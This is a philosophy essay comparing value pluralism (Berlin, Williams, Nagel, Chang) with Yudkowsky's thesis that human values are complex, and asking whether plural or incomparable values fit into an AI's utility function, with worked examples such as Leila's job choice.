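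Nagel sorted the considerations that conflict in these cases into five types. A surgeon whose hospital wants her to enrol her patients in a trial could face all five. She has special obligations to her patients because they came to her for treatment. Like everyone, they also have a general right not to be experimented on without consent. If the trial succeeds, it may benefit thousands of people, which is a matter of utility, Nagel's term for effects on everyone's welfare. Understanding the disease would be a worthwhile achievement even apart from its uses, and Nagel calls values of this sort perfectionist ends. Finally, the surgeon has spent ten years on her own line of research, and this commitment gives her a reason to continue it that her colleagues don't have.

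Nagel thinks it unlikely that the five can be correctly ranked so that, for instance, any obligation beats any amount of utility. Even if one value usually takes priority over another, a large amount of the lesser value will outweigh a small amount of the greater. The surgeon may break a promise to telephone a patient at noon if somebody is bleeding to death in the next room.

A more flexible scheme would give each type a weight and add up the results, but Nagel doubted that any general system of priorities was the right method. The five types differ in form as well as in strength. Utility takes account of everyone's welfare impartially, whereas an obligation or a commitment belongs to a particular person. Rights restrict what we may do to people even for the sake of good results. Suppose the surgeon could stop two other hospitals from experimenting on people without consent by experimenting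 on one person without consent herself. Fewer people's rights would be violated, but most people think that the right of the person in front of her is a reason not to do it. A sum of good and bad results leaves that reason out.

Nagel relied on judgement instead of a system. He compared it to what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which people show in their decisions over time more than in any principles they can state. On this view, someone can decide well without a complete theory of how to decide.

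Nagel's appeal to "judgement" may only name the problem. If two experienced surgeons disagree about the trial, he has no rule for deciding which of them is right. He could answer that many skills work without rules, and that people can tell a good translation from a bad one without a formula. But this answer is more convincing for translation, because a critic can check a translation against the original text, while a surgeon's critics have only their own judgement to rely on.

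### Four separable claims

Berlin, Williams and Nagel made four claims between them: there are several basic values (*plurality*); nobody could fully realise all of them together, even in principle (*incompatibility*); these values have no common unit of measurement (*incommensurability*); and even the right choice can leave a loss behind (*remainder*).

| Claim | Berlin | Williams | Nagel |
|---|---|---|---|
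| Plurality | Yes | Yes | Yes, with five types of value |
| Incompatibility | Yes, his main claim | Yes | Yes, in practical conflicts |
| Incommensurability | Yes, for some values | Yes, but reason can settle some conflicts | Yes, and some options are incomparable |
| Remainder | Yes, as "irreparable loss" | Yes, even after the right choice | Yes, at least in true dilemmas |

A person could accept plurality without accepting any further claim about values. A hermit who cared only about his health and birdsong would have two basic values and might never have to choose between them.

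Values can also be incompatible without being incommensurable, or the reverse. If the judge from the earlier example counted one year of mercy as worth two years of justice, she would have a common unit, but she still couldn't give the guilty man his full sentence and also let him off part of it. Conversely, there may be no unit for measuring friendship against music, yet people can enjoy both by going to a concert with a friend.

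Nor does the lack of a unit prevent comparison, as with the lifelong friend and the five-pound note. Chang traces the idea of incommensurability back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. But the diagonal is obviously longer than the side. (As Chang notes, this was not even a true case of two things with no common scale, since the real numbers measure both.)

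Incommensurability and remainder are more closely connected. Chang distinguishes a weak claim, that no single unit measures all values, from a strong claim, that no two values share a unit even in a particular choice. If the strong claim is true, she says, one value can't fully substitute for another, so every choice between them loses something, even a choice of the better option. An exciting job in a distant city doesn't replace the friends someone leaves behind, even if taking the job is right. Berlin's remark that not all goals are commensurable commits him only to the weak claim, so he needs other support for the losses he describes.

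### A missed concert

Suppose Anna has promised her brother that she will come to his first concert. On the way she finds a cyclist with a broken leg on an empty road, and she misses the concert because she waits with him until the ambulance arrives. She was clearly right to stay, but most people would still expect her to apologise to her brother and try hard to get to his next concert.

This looks awkward for a monist. If well-being is the only basic value, Anna chose the larger amount of it, and it's hard to see what she has to regret. Nobody who takes a twenty-pound note over a ten-pound note regrets the ten pounds.

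However, Chang cites Michael Stocker and Thomas Hurka for the view that even a monist can rationally regret a lesser good. Stocker observed that one value can have different aspects. The sudden pleasure of good news is unlike the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach, so a person who gets one may miss the other. Hurka argues that two goods can be distinct even when they are good in the same way. The twenty-pound note buys everything that the ten-pound note would have, but the cyclist's relief does nothing for Anna's brother. A monist can therefore say that the brother's happiness was worth having, that nobody now has it, and that Anna may reasonably be sorry.

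Hurka's explanation shows that regret alone doesn't prove pluralism. A pluralist can reply that the explanation accounts for a loss but not for a *moral* loss. Suppose Anna was also going to give a spare ticket to a stranger at the door, who would have gained as much happiness from it as her brother would have gained from seeing her there. Anna can be sorry about both losses, but she had promised the stranger nothing and owes him no apology. The amount of happiness lost can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both cases.

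The monist might say that apologising after breaking a promise preserves trust and so makes everyone happier in the long run. This explains well why it is useful for Anna to feel that she owes her brother something, but it doesn't show that she owes him anything. A strict monist may have to say that she doesn't, and some monists will say so willingly.

Pluralists also have to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Fives (2024) objects to Williams that showing this takes a further step. This seems correct, because most defeated reasons give no cause for regret. A diner who had some reason to order the soup, but a better reason to order the fish, has no need to regret passing up the soup.

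In Anna's case the missing step is probably that her brother had a claim on her. The cyclist's injury outweighed this claim without cancelling it. If her brother had released her from the promise beforehand, he would have had no claim and she would have had no need to apologise. But this answer works only where somebody has a claim. A woman who gives up music to become a painter may lose something important without wronging anyone. Many of the losses Berlin had in mind are like hers, and Hurka's explanation may be enough to account for them.

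Even moral loss doesn't require several basic values. Suppose Anna believed that keeping promises was the only basic value. If she had promised, by an honest mistake, to be at two concerts at the same time, she would still owe an apology to whichever performer she disappointed. Her case is a problem for monists who add all value into one total, but a monist whose only basic value is keeping promises can accept it.

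## Whether complexity and plurality are the same claim

Even if someone's only basic value is keeping promises, the rule a programmer would need to sort every case correctly could be very long. She may think that a promise made at gunpoint doesn't count, that a promise to a dead friend does, and that a promise to help somebody move house doesn't cover moving stolen goods.

The number of basic values someone has and the length of the description their goal requires seem to be different things. If the complexity thesis and value pluralism had the same content, nobody could consistently accept one and deny the other. To show that they differ, we only need to describe coherent values that make one claim true and the other false. These values can be very odd, since we are only asking whether either claim implies the other.

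| | A short goal would be enough | No short goal would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| One basic value | Crude hedonism | Satisfying one person's intricate desires |
| Several basic values | Diamonds and proofs | A long list of goods, taken at face value |

Frankena quotes Bentham's remark that, for equal amounts of pleasure, the children's game of push-pin is as good as poetry. Suppose a whole population agrees, and neuroscientists discover that pleasure is one kind of signal in the brain. A programmer could then use a few lines of code to instruct an AI to maximize that signal. The AI would make the huge number of contented brains from Yudkowsky's example, and the population would welcome this. These people have one basic value, and the complexity thesis is false of them.

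A second population cares about diamonds and mathematical proofs, and values each for its own sake. A diamond is carbon in a certain crystal structure, and a proof is a string of symbols that a short checking program accepts. These people will always swap one gram of diamond for one proof. They have two basic values, but a full description of their goal might fit on a page.

If the rate of exchange depended on the season, the age of the person trading and many other things instead of being fixed, the rule for trading could be very long even though both goods were easy to define. Each additional basic value needs a definition and a way of weighing it against the others, so having many basic values makes a long description of the goal more likely. But it doesn't guarantee one, so pluralism doesn't entail the complexity thesis.

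Frankena's list belongs in the last cell if we take it at face value, as Yudkowsky does in *William Frankena's list of terminal values*. Each item is then good in itself, and many of them have no short definition. Most people who have thought about it would probably place human values here. Both claims are true in this cell, so they are easy to confuse.

### One value with a long description

The remaining cell is for a monist whose goal takes a long description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical theory on which things are valuable only because one particular person desires them. Suppose that person is Petra, who wants hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge. The theory's only basic value is the satisfaction of Petra's desires, but she wants doughnuts because of what they are like, not as a means to something else she wants.

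Petra's ranking of the three changes with her circumstances. Ignoring ties, there are six ways to rank three things. If her ranking depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether she is cold and whether she has eaten, there are 2^20 possible situations, or just over a million. If her rankings follow no pattern, recording them all takes about 2.7 million bits. Real desires have plenty of pattern, which would greatly reduce the number of bits needed, but they also involve far more than three objects and twenty facts.

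The instruction "give Petra what she wants" is only five words, but it is a meta solution, which works only if the AI can ask Petra or observe her. Without that help, the AI needs the table of rankings. The directly written goal is therefore long even though the theory of value is short, because the goal can't refer to Petra as the theory does.

Now suppose Petra has a neighbour, Ivan, who would make the same choices as her in every situation. He thinks baths, doughnuts and knowledge are each good in their own right, and that he wants them because they are good. A programmer would write the same table for both of them. If each of them is right about what makes these things good, Petra's table serves one basic value and Ivan's serves three, but no one could tell this from the program.

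A pluralist may doubt that Petra's theory can be made plausible and remain monist. As it stands, it implies that anything she wants is valuable, including things she wants only by mistake. The philosopher James Griffin therefore counted only informed desires, but he saw a danger that the features of the desired objects would then explain their value and the desires would become irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any limit on which desires count seems to introduce another value.

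This seems right about some limits but not others. If Petra wants to eat a mushroom only because she mistakenly thinks it is edible, we can discount the desire by appealing only to her other desires, such as staying alive. But if she knows all the facts and still wants to spend her life humiliating Ivan, we can't discount that desire without a further value, such as kindness. A desire theory that corrects only mistakes about facts can therefore remain monist, although it has to accept some ugly desires. Even the crude version is coherent, which shows that the complexity thesis doesn't entail pluralism.

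### Counting basic values

These verdicts depend on how we count basic values, which is harder than it looks. Heathwood (2015) points out in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* that the pleasure of drinking coffee and the pleasure of finishing a logic proof are different kinds of thing. If both are good, hedonism may seem to be a form of pluralism. Conversely, someone who values both pleasure and knowledge could claim to value just one kind of thing, whatever is either pleasure or knowledge.

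Heathwood solves this by asking what makes each thing good. For a hedonist, the coffee was good because it was pleasant, and although it was also a pleasure of taste, that isn't why it was good. A person who values both pleasure and knowledge gives two different explanations, one for the coffee and another for what they learned from the newspaper. It would be odd to say the coffee was good because it was "either pleasure or knowledge".

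On this way of counting, a foundational pluralist needs at least two such explanations, while a non-foundational pluralist may give the same one for every good. Petra's case shows that the complexity thesis can be true without foundational pluralism. Non-foundational pluralism, in turn, doesn't imply the complexity thesis. A crude hedonist also chooses between concerts, friends and dinners, but she values them all as means to pleasure, so the programmer can leave them out and write down pleasure. The programmer can't leave out Petra's baths and doughnuts, because she doesn't want them as a means to something simpler.

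The complexity thesis requires that the things people want do not all follow from some short description. This could be true whether or not those things have one ultimate explanation.

### The case for sameness

Someone who thinks the two claims are the same can accept the grid but say that it hardly matters, because nobody cares only about diamonds and proofs, and a monist whose single value takes a long time to describe may really be a pluralist. A difficulty that Chang raises for monists supports this last point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a simpler monist account of the good is less likely to explain why our choices are so complicated, but adding complexity to the account brings it closer to pluralism.

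Yudkowsky's programmer seems to be a case of this. She starts with what looks like one value, worthwhile happiness, and ends up asking for real relationships as well. Yudkowsky writes in the Arbital entry that the AI cannot guess such answers because they involve "new things you want", which sounds like discovering that one phrase covered several values.

However, a long definition doesn't necessarily contain several values. An explanation can lengthen a goal by adding a value or by clarifying one already there, though some cases will be borderline. When the programmer says that a relationship must be real, even if a simulated one would feel exactly the same, she shows that she cares about something besides the feeling. The promise-keeper may only be clarifying what she cared about all along when she says that a promise made at gunpoint doesn't count. Chang's difficulty affects the programmer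 more than the promise-keeper.

The desire theory also partly avoids Chang's difficulty. It is a simple monism about the good, but it can explain complicated choices because desires are complicated. Griffin observed that someone may want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another. Petra, for example, might prefer a little knowledge to any number of doughnuts, even if she never tired of doughnuts. But the theory has trouble explaining why Petra's cruel desires should count, and Chang's warning applies again there.

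The way Yudkowsky argues also supports the view that the two claims are the same. He starts from goods that "aren't reducible to each other", as pluralists do, and compares value to machinery with many independent gears. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross used a similar method in 1930, when he asked his readers to imagine two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious people. If the first is better, pleasure can't be the only good. He then imagined two universes equal in virtue, one with widespread pleasure and the other with widespread pain, to show that pleasure is good too.

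Heathwood calls this the straightforward argument for pluralism. Yudkowsky's comparison between a free society and a mass of contented brains has the same form as Ross's first step. In both cases we keep the proposed single good, take away something else, and notice that we mind the loss. If the test is whether the two claims rest on the same reasons, then the complexity thesis is fairly close to a restatement of pluralism.

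But such comparisons support the complexity claim better than the plurality claim. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people convincing and pleasant illusions for the rest of their lives. Some people think this life would be worse than an ordinary one, though more pleasant, and conclude that pleasure isn't the only good. Heathwood replies on the monist's behalf that life on the machine satisfies fewer desires. Someone who wants to climb a mountain, for example, gets only the experience of climbing one. So a monist who thinks desire satisfaction is the only basic value can agree that life on the machine is worse. Whichever explanation is right, the programmer has learned that "maximise pleasure" is a bad goal.

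### Describing values and explaining them

The best reason to keep the claims apart is that the complexity thesis concerns the length of a description, while pluralism concerns why things are valuable. Yudkowsky's imaginary machine that re-runs the history of evolution would be a short program for finding human values, but it wouldn't explain why friendship is good. If somebody built and ran it, Berlin would have no reason to conclude that liberty and equality were one value.

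Other short descriptions would be just as irrelevant to him. Adding a command to a programming language can shorten the description of a goal by a thousand lines, but it can't reduce five basic values to one. Length is also a matter of degree, so Yudkowsky has to decide how long a description can be before the goal no longer counts as simple. Pluralism is true if there are at least two basic values, even if both are very easy to define.

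The claims also seem to have different subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pluralism as a claim about "the normative domain", meaning what is actually valuable. The complexity thesis is about what people would judge good and, under the truth condition in the Arbital entry, about the available methods of building AI. A new programming technique could therefore make the complexity thesis false, but it could not change whether justice and mercy are both basic values.

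A hedonist who thinks most people are wrong about what is good can therefore accept the complexity thesis and reject pluralism. Heathwood describes two ways such a monist might explain away the belief that things other than pleasure are good in themselves. We may mistake a very reliable means to pleasure, such as learning something new, for an end. Or believing that certain things were valuable in themselves may have been useful to our ancestors, whether or not the belief was true. A hedonist who accepts these explanations can still agree that the contented brains would horrify people and that no briefly stated goal would satisfy them, even though she thinks their horror would be mistaken.

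This difference in subject is less secure than the difference between describing and explaining. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky also claims that "normativity" has no simple core, which sounds like a claim about what is actually valuable. If the right values are those people would hold after ideal reflection, the hedonist can no longer call everyone's reflective judgement a mistake, and the two subjects become the same. But the distinction between Petra and Ivan would remain, because they could reflect for as long as they liked and keep making identical choices, and there would still be two possible answers to what makes baths good.

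### Moore, Ross and Frankena

Crafte's post paired Yudkowsky with Berlin, but other pluralists are a closer match. Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, argues that philosophers use the name "value pluralism" for two views. According to weak pluralism, several different properties can make things good, but there is only one kind of goodness, just as books, shoes and a kettle can all make a suitcase heavier although there is only one kind of weight. According to strong pluralism, there are several kinds of goodness with no common scale, so comparing two goods is more like comparing the suitcase's weight with its color.

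Tucker counts Berlin and Williams among the strong pluralists, and Moore and Ross among the weak ones. Moore is also described as a monist, which is true only of his view of goodness itself. He was a pluralist about what makes things good, because he thought that affection and beauty each did so independently.

According to Heathwood, Moore considered personal affection and the appreciation of beauty the greatest goods, and he also counted the mere existence of beautiful things as a good. He was less sure about mere consciousness. Ross listed four goods: virtue, pleasure that is both innocent and deserved, knowledge, and the distribution of pleasure and pain according to virtue and vice. He left out the enjoyment of beauty because he thought it was a blend of pleasure and insight, which the list already covered. In effect, Ross was compressing his list until he thought nothing more could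 be reduced.

Moore's view closely resembles the kind of goal that alignment writers have in mind. He held that we compare outcomes by how much goodness they contain (though he thought a whole could be worth more or less than the sum of its parts), and that we ought to bring about as much goodness as we can. Tucker argues that strong pluralism rules out any instruction to maximise goodness, since nobody can maximise a total of things that have no common scale. He treats incommensurability and incomparability as inseparable, so a strong pluralist who follows Chang in separating them may not accept all of Tucker's conclusions. Still, a function that awards points for friendship, knowledge and freedom fits Moore's view much more easily than Berlin's.

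The complexity thesis doesn't depend on Berlin's tragic conflicts either. Suppose a society could have everything on Frankena's list in full, without sacrificing anything. Berlin's main claim would be false there. But someone who wanted an AI to build that society would still have to describe true friendship, worthwhile adventure and everything else on the list, and the description would be just as long as if the goods conflicted.

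Frankena comes closer to Berlin than Moore does, since he thought some kinds of satisfaction had no common measure. But he was mainly interested in how to combine goods. Like Plato, he described the good life as a mixed one, and he thought it needed a pattern as well as good contents. He mentions suggestions that a life should have unity in variety, balance and rhythm, and that it should alternate novelty and adventure with continuity and tradition. He doubted that any fixed order of goods would suit everyone, because people differ too much. These concerns would be familiar to a programmer who has tried to write down what makes a life go well, though they are far from Agamemnon's choice about his daughter.

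None of the three was making Yudkowsky's claim about length. Ross's list of four goods looks short, but he wasn't asking how much code it would take to define virtue. Moore even held that goodness was simple, meaning that it had no parts and so could not be defined. That wouldn't make goodness easy to program, because a programmer would have no definition to put into code. Arbital links the complexity thesis to a warning that people underestimate how complex value is because goodness feels like a simple property. That warning could be sound even if Moore was right.

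### Whether simplicity favours one value

Monists have an argument that doesn't depend on which single value they prefer. We normally choose the simpler of two theories when both fit the evidence, and a theory with one basic value is simpler than a theory with five. A list of values also seems to leave unexplained why some things are on it and others aren't. Griffin's list is roughly accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations, and we can ask why it includes these five but not self-respect. If the pluralist answers that all five share some feature, that feature looks like the one thing that makes them good, and the pluralist has become a monist.

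Heathwood suggests that the pluralist could in turn ask the monist why pleasure, and not knowledge, is the only basic good. The monist may have no better answer than the pluralist, because explanations of value have to stop somewhere, and stopping at one basic good isn't obviously less arbitrary than stopping at five.

The philosopher Patricia Marino rejects the demand for simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an explanation with fewer basic principles isn't necessarily better. If there are in fact several values, the explanation that mentions several is better because it is true. A review of her book *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that she thinks pluralism fits the way people actually reason about ethics, moving back and forth between principles and particular cases. *Why One Basic Principle?* (Brand-Ballard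 2007) mentions a harsher criticism from other pluralists, that only an excessive taste for simplicity, or a desire to imitate natural science, could lead anyone to base all our duties on one principle.

Marino still needs some appeal to simplicity. Someone could propose that friendship is valuable and that friendships formed on Tuesdays have a tiny extra value, too small for anyone to notice. This fits our judgements as well as the ordinary view does, and the obvious reason to reject it is that the extra clause explains nothing. But Marino can reject such clauses and still deny that the remaining values must reduce to one. Her answer defeats the presumption in favour of monism, though it doesn't show that there are several basic values.

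Yudkowsky also distrusts the feeling that what is right ought to be simple, but he goes further than Marino and expects attempts to compress value to fail. Even if the monist's argument succeeded, it wouldn't refute him, because it is about how few things explain value. If philosophers agreed that satisfying desires was the only basic value, the programmer would still have to write down everything Petra wants.

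## Whether plural values can be put into one utility function

The programmer's table of everything Petra wants is close to a utility function, since we can turn any finite ranking into one by giving higher numbers to higher-ranked outcomes. Early alignment writers usually described human values as a utility function. Yudkowsky thought this function would be very long, but even a very long one gives each outcome a single number.

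A pluralist might object that using one number brings back the supervalue, or that nobody can rank certain outcomes against each other. Writers often treat these as one objection, but only the first is fairly easy to answer.

### Numbers that record a ranking

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) uses a shopping example to explain what the numbers in a utility function mean. A shopper can afford either three apples and four oranges or five apples and two oranges, and she chooses the first bundle. An economist records this preference by giving the first bundle a higher number, perhaps 10 against 9. The numbers 1,000 and 2 would work just as well, because only their order matters. So the 10 isn't ten units of anything, and the shopper doesn't have to believe that apples and oranges are good because they contain some third thing.

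Ross could rank whole worlds in the same way, by considering their virtue, knowledge and pleasure, and someone else could then number the list. If we asked him what made the top world good, he would still mention its virtue and knowledge, since the number would only record where he had ranked it.

A monist might reply that Ross must be ranking the worlds in some respect, and that this respect is the supervalue. Chang, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, accepts the first half of this reply. She argues that every comparison needs a "covering value", a respect in which one thing is better than another. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present, but it makes no sense to call it better unless there is some respect in which it is better. Several other values usually contribute to a covering value. Philosophical talent, for example, includes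 originality, clarity of thought and insight. A committee can rank two philosophers by talent without thinking that originality and clarity are the same, or that talent is what makes those qualities worth having. Ross could likewise rank worlds by "overall goodness" without treating it as a supervalue.

Gambles make the pluralist's position less comfortable. Under uncertainty, an optimiser averages the scores of the possible outcomes, so the sizes of the gaps between scores start to matter. Suppose a woman ranks a year of travel above a year of study, and study above a year in an office. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed year of study and a coin toss between travel and the office, then study must score exactly halfway between them, for instance 5 if travel scores 10 and the office scores 0. Chang calls this an interval scale. Like the Celsius scale, it measures differences but has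 no meaningful zero.

An interval scale looks like a common unit. The pluralist can answer that it measures which risks the woman will take, which is a fact about her preferences and not about why study is good. But anyone who thinks two values never share a unit, even in a particular choice, should doubt that she always has an exact point of indifference.

### Completeness and continuity

A utility function can represent a ranking only if the ranking is complete, meaning that for every pair of options, either one is better or the two are equally good. This is because, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough, because we can number the options from worst to best and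 give tied options the same number.

If outcomes can vary smoothly, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. Chang describes values that "trump" others, so that any amount of the first outranks every amount of the second. In her example, the use of one's limbs trumps eating chocolate. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by how well he can move, and considers chocolate only to break ties. He can rank every pair of outcomes, but no utility function can represent his ranking.

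To see why, take any level of movement. The outcome with that level and a bar of chocolate must get a higher number than the outcome with that level alone, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. But a continuous range has more points than there are fractions, so there are too many levels of movement for each to have its own gap.

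The continuity condition excludes this ranking. Roughly, if one outcome is better than another, it should still be better after a small enough change to either. The man's tie-breaking rule violates this condition. He prefers having the chocolate to not having it, but his preference reverses if getting the bar means losing even the tiniest amount of movement.

Continuity isn't a serious obstacle for most pluralists. A computer can store only finitely many levels of value, and a programmer could use two numbers, comparing the second only when the first are equal. Strict trumping is also rare. Someone who would accept no risk to his limbs for the sake of chocolate could never cross the road to buy it. Chang similarly argues that an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working twenty hours a day instead of sixteen isn't mistaken about the value of life if she goes home for dinner. Completeness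 is much harder for the pluralist to accept.

### The small-improvement argument

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang uses the case to explain the standard argument against completeness. The student thinks neither option is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to either would settle the matter. But he would still be stuck if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought, so the options aren't equally good either.

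Leila is choosing between two jobs, and she scores each for how interesting the work is and how much time it leaves for her family. Job A scores 8 and 3, and job B scores 3 and 8. A third offer, A+, is the same as A but with slightly more interesting work, so it scores 8.5 and 3. She multiplies each job's two scores by weights that add up to 1, then adds the results to get a total.

| Weight on interest | A | A+ | B |
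|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

A+ beats A whenever interest has positive weight. But B beats A+ at a weight of 0.4 and loses to it at 0.6. If one of these weights is correct, there is a correct ranking. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable and none is correct, then A+ is better than A, but neither is better than, worse than or equal to B. The improved job would beat B at every reasonable weight only if its interest score rose above 10.5.

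No utility function can represent a ranking in which A+ is above A but not above B, and neither A nor B is above the other. If A and B get the same number, A+ must get a higher number than B, and if they get different numbers, one of them is ranked above the other.

Some philosophers reply that there is always a correct ranking, though it may be hard to know. Suppose Leila thinks the correct weight is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. She can then average the totals, which gives 5.5 for A, 5.75 for A+ and 5.5 for B, so the small improvement does put A+ ahead of B. This distinguishes not knowing the correct weight from there being no correct weight. If Sartre's student merely didn't know the correct weight, we might expect a small improvement to decide his choice too.

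The argument isn't conclusive, because people seldom have exact probabilities for questions like these, and the student may be too unsure of himself to notice a small difference. Wang says most philosophers in the field think such choices would remain hard even with full information, but the minority view is difficult to refute. The argument depends on the improved option not being better, and we know only that the student doesn't *judge* it to be better.

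### Parity and imprecise comparison

So far Leila's jobs look incomparable. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang instead thinks that many such options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Two options on a par are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, like careers as a physician and an architect. We tend to assume there are only three relations because we think of values as being like lengths, and one length can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

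Chang thinks the distinction matters for how we should choose. If two options are incomparable, reasons cannot guide the choice between them, so it is permissible to toss a coin. If they are on a par, she thinks that relation alone never makes tossing a coin permissible, though someone might have an outside reason to do it, such as being short of time. Wang disagrees, and thinks it is fine to toss a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. That seems right about holidays, but it would be odd for Sartre's student to decide by tossing a coin.

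Rational choice may be possible between options on a par, but a utility function can't represent how they compare. Any numbers we assign to them will either be equal or make one larger, even though the options are not equally good and neither is better.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had a related idea, that some comparisons are imprecise. Chang reports his suggestion that we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian. A great poet and a great historian may be roughly but not exactly equal, and a slightly better poem wouldn't change that. But a mediocre historian is clearly worse than a great poet. According to a catalogue summary of Parfit's 1991 article on Berlin in the Times Literary Supplement, he complained that the political philosopher John Gray had confused incommensurability with incomparability in interpreting Berlin.

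### Whether Berlin rules out a utility function

This confusion also weakens *The Specification Trap*'s case against utility functions. The paper argues that a utility function puts all possible states of the world in a single order, and that value pluralism denies there is such an order. The first claim is correct. The paper bases the second on Berlin's claim that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure, but this doesn't rule out a single order, because someone could rank every possible outcome, pair by pair, without a unit for measuring any of them.

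Berlin's main claim, that great goods exclude one another, doesn't show that plural values can't be put into one utility function. A judge can't give a guilty man both full justice and full mercy, but she might still be able to rank every sentence she could impose from best to worst. A utility function also doesn't need a final order of priority among values, which Berlin rejected, because it scores outcomes rather than values and so can favour liberty in one situation and equality in another.

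The argument needs the further premise that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. Nagel is a better source for this premise than Berlin, because in the practical conflicts he describes, neither option is better and the two aren't evenly balanced. Berlin comes close when he says that we can understand both the artist who sacrifices his family to a masterpiece and the one who doesn't. But we can understand both and still think that one of them chose slightly better. Williams's claim that values have no single currency also leaves open whether every pair of outcomes has a ranking.

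A single unranked pair rules out a complete utility function, so the paper's conclusion may well be true even though it doesn't follow from the claim about measurement. It's less clear how much harm this failure does. Suppose an AI chooses for Leila with a fixed weight of 0.5 and takes A+ over B. It treats a hard choice as an easy one, but it picks a job she could reasonably have picked herself. The complexity thesis is about getting outcomes that people would judge good, and a utility function can sometimes produce those even if it misrepresents the values behind them.

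The harm is easier to see when one system makes the same kind of choice for everyone. If a million people face Leila's choice, some will take the interesting job and others will take the one that leaves time for their families. An AI with a fixed weight would choose the same job for all of them. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang called forcing a ranking on options that are on a par "a kind of value distortion" and said that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment.

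### Eckersley's impossibility argument

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). He argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't use a utility function in the strict sense. His evidence came from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

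One of Parfit's puzzles begins with a million very happy people. Suppose we add another million whose lives are less happy but well worth living, and whose existence harms nobody. This doesn't seem to make things worse. We then make all two million equally happy, at a level above the previous average. This seems better. If we keep repeating these two steps, we eventually get an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Each step seemed acceptable, but most people think the final world is much worse than the first.

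No utility function can agree with all of these judgements, because the score would have to never fall from one world to the next and yet be lower for the last world than for the first. Eckersley proposed giving AI systems uncertain objectives instead, either by leaving some outcomes unranked or by assigning probabilities to several complete rankings. He then adapted the theorems to show the minimum uncertainty that the conflicting judgements require.

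This argument doesn't depend on plural values. Even somebody who thought welfare was the only basic value would have to give up one of the judgements, and some utilitarians accept the enormous population. But incomparability is one way to block the argument, because the first step fails if the world with the extra million people is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the original.

### Using several scores or several functions

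When engineers have more than one objective, they usually add them up. Wang describes how a self-driving car scores each possible path with a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

The main alternative keeps the scores separate. An option is Pareto optimal if no available option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Of Leila's offers, A+ and B are Pareto optimal, but A is not, because A+ is more interesting and leaves just as much time. Wang reports a study that used this method to compare rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, recorded results such as the number of deaths and how much access differed between regions, and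 identified the Pareto optimal policies. They left the choice among these to policymakers.

This method doesn't force a ranking on anyone, but it leaves out rankings that people do have. If cake is one of the objectives, then preventing an atrocity and eating a slice of cake are both Pareto optimal, although nobody finds that choice hard. Nor can the method distinguish between options that are equally good and options that are incomparable. (Wang uses the word "incommensurable" for the latter.)

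Wang suggests giving an AI many utility functions with slightly different weights and having it prefer one option to another only when all of them agree. The idea comes from a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a divided jury. With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, all three functions would rank A+ above A, so Leila's AI would prefer A+ to A, but it would report the choice between A+ and B as hard. The choice would stay hard despite the small improvement from A to A+, which is the result we wanted.

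Wang doesn't test the design, and it would probably be slower and more expensive than a single function. Someone also has to decide which functions to include. If Leila's lowest weight on interest were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the improved job would need an interest score of about 12.3, not 10.5, to beat B every time. The programmer now has to choose two exact limits instead of one exact weight. This still seems to be an improvement, because it is often easier to say which weights are clearly unreasonable than which one is correct.

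Representing incomparability in this way needn't make a goal much longer. Suppose the people who value only diamonds and proofs have no correct rate of exchange between them, and that anything from half a gram to two grams of diamond per proof is reasonable. With a few more lines of code, a programmer can check each choice at both ends of this range and call it hard if the results disagree. These people's goal is therefore short even though some of their options are incomparable, while Petra's table is very long even though it gives a complete ranking. How long a goal's description has to be is a separate question from whether everything can be ranked, and the complexity thesis is only about the length.

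### Machines that stop at hard choices

*The Specification Trap* objects that all these methods only postpone the weighing of values. To act, the AI has to choose one option. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human, and the paper finds fault with each. The complaint about arbitrary choice seems too strong, since a coin toss between two holidays doesn't betray anyone's values. The complaint is more convincing when the choice is about a child's foster placement.

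Chang recommends asking a human. In New Statesman (2021), she complained that AI design treats values as quantities even though there is "no meterstick of human values". She proposes replacing this approach with the Parity Model, which Oxford's Faculty of Law describes in *The Parity Model*. An AI built on it could report that one option is better, that the two are equal, or that they are on a par.

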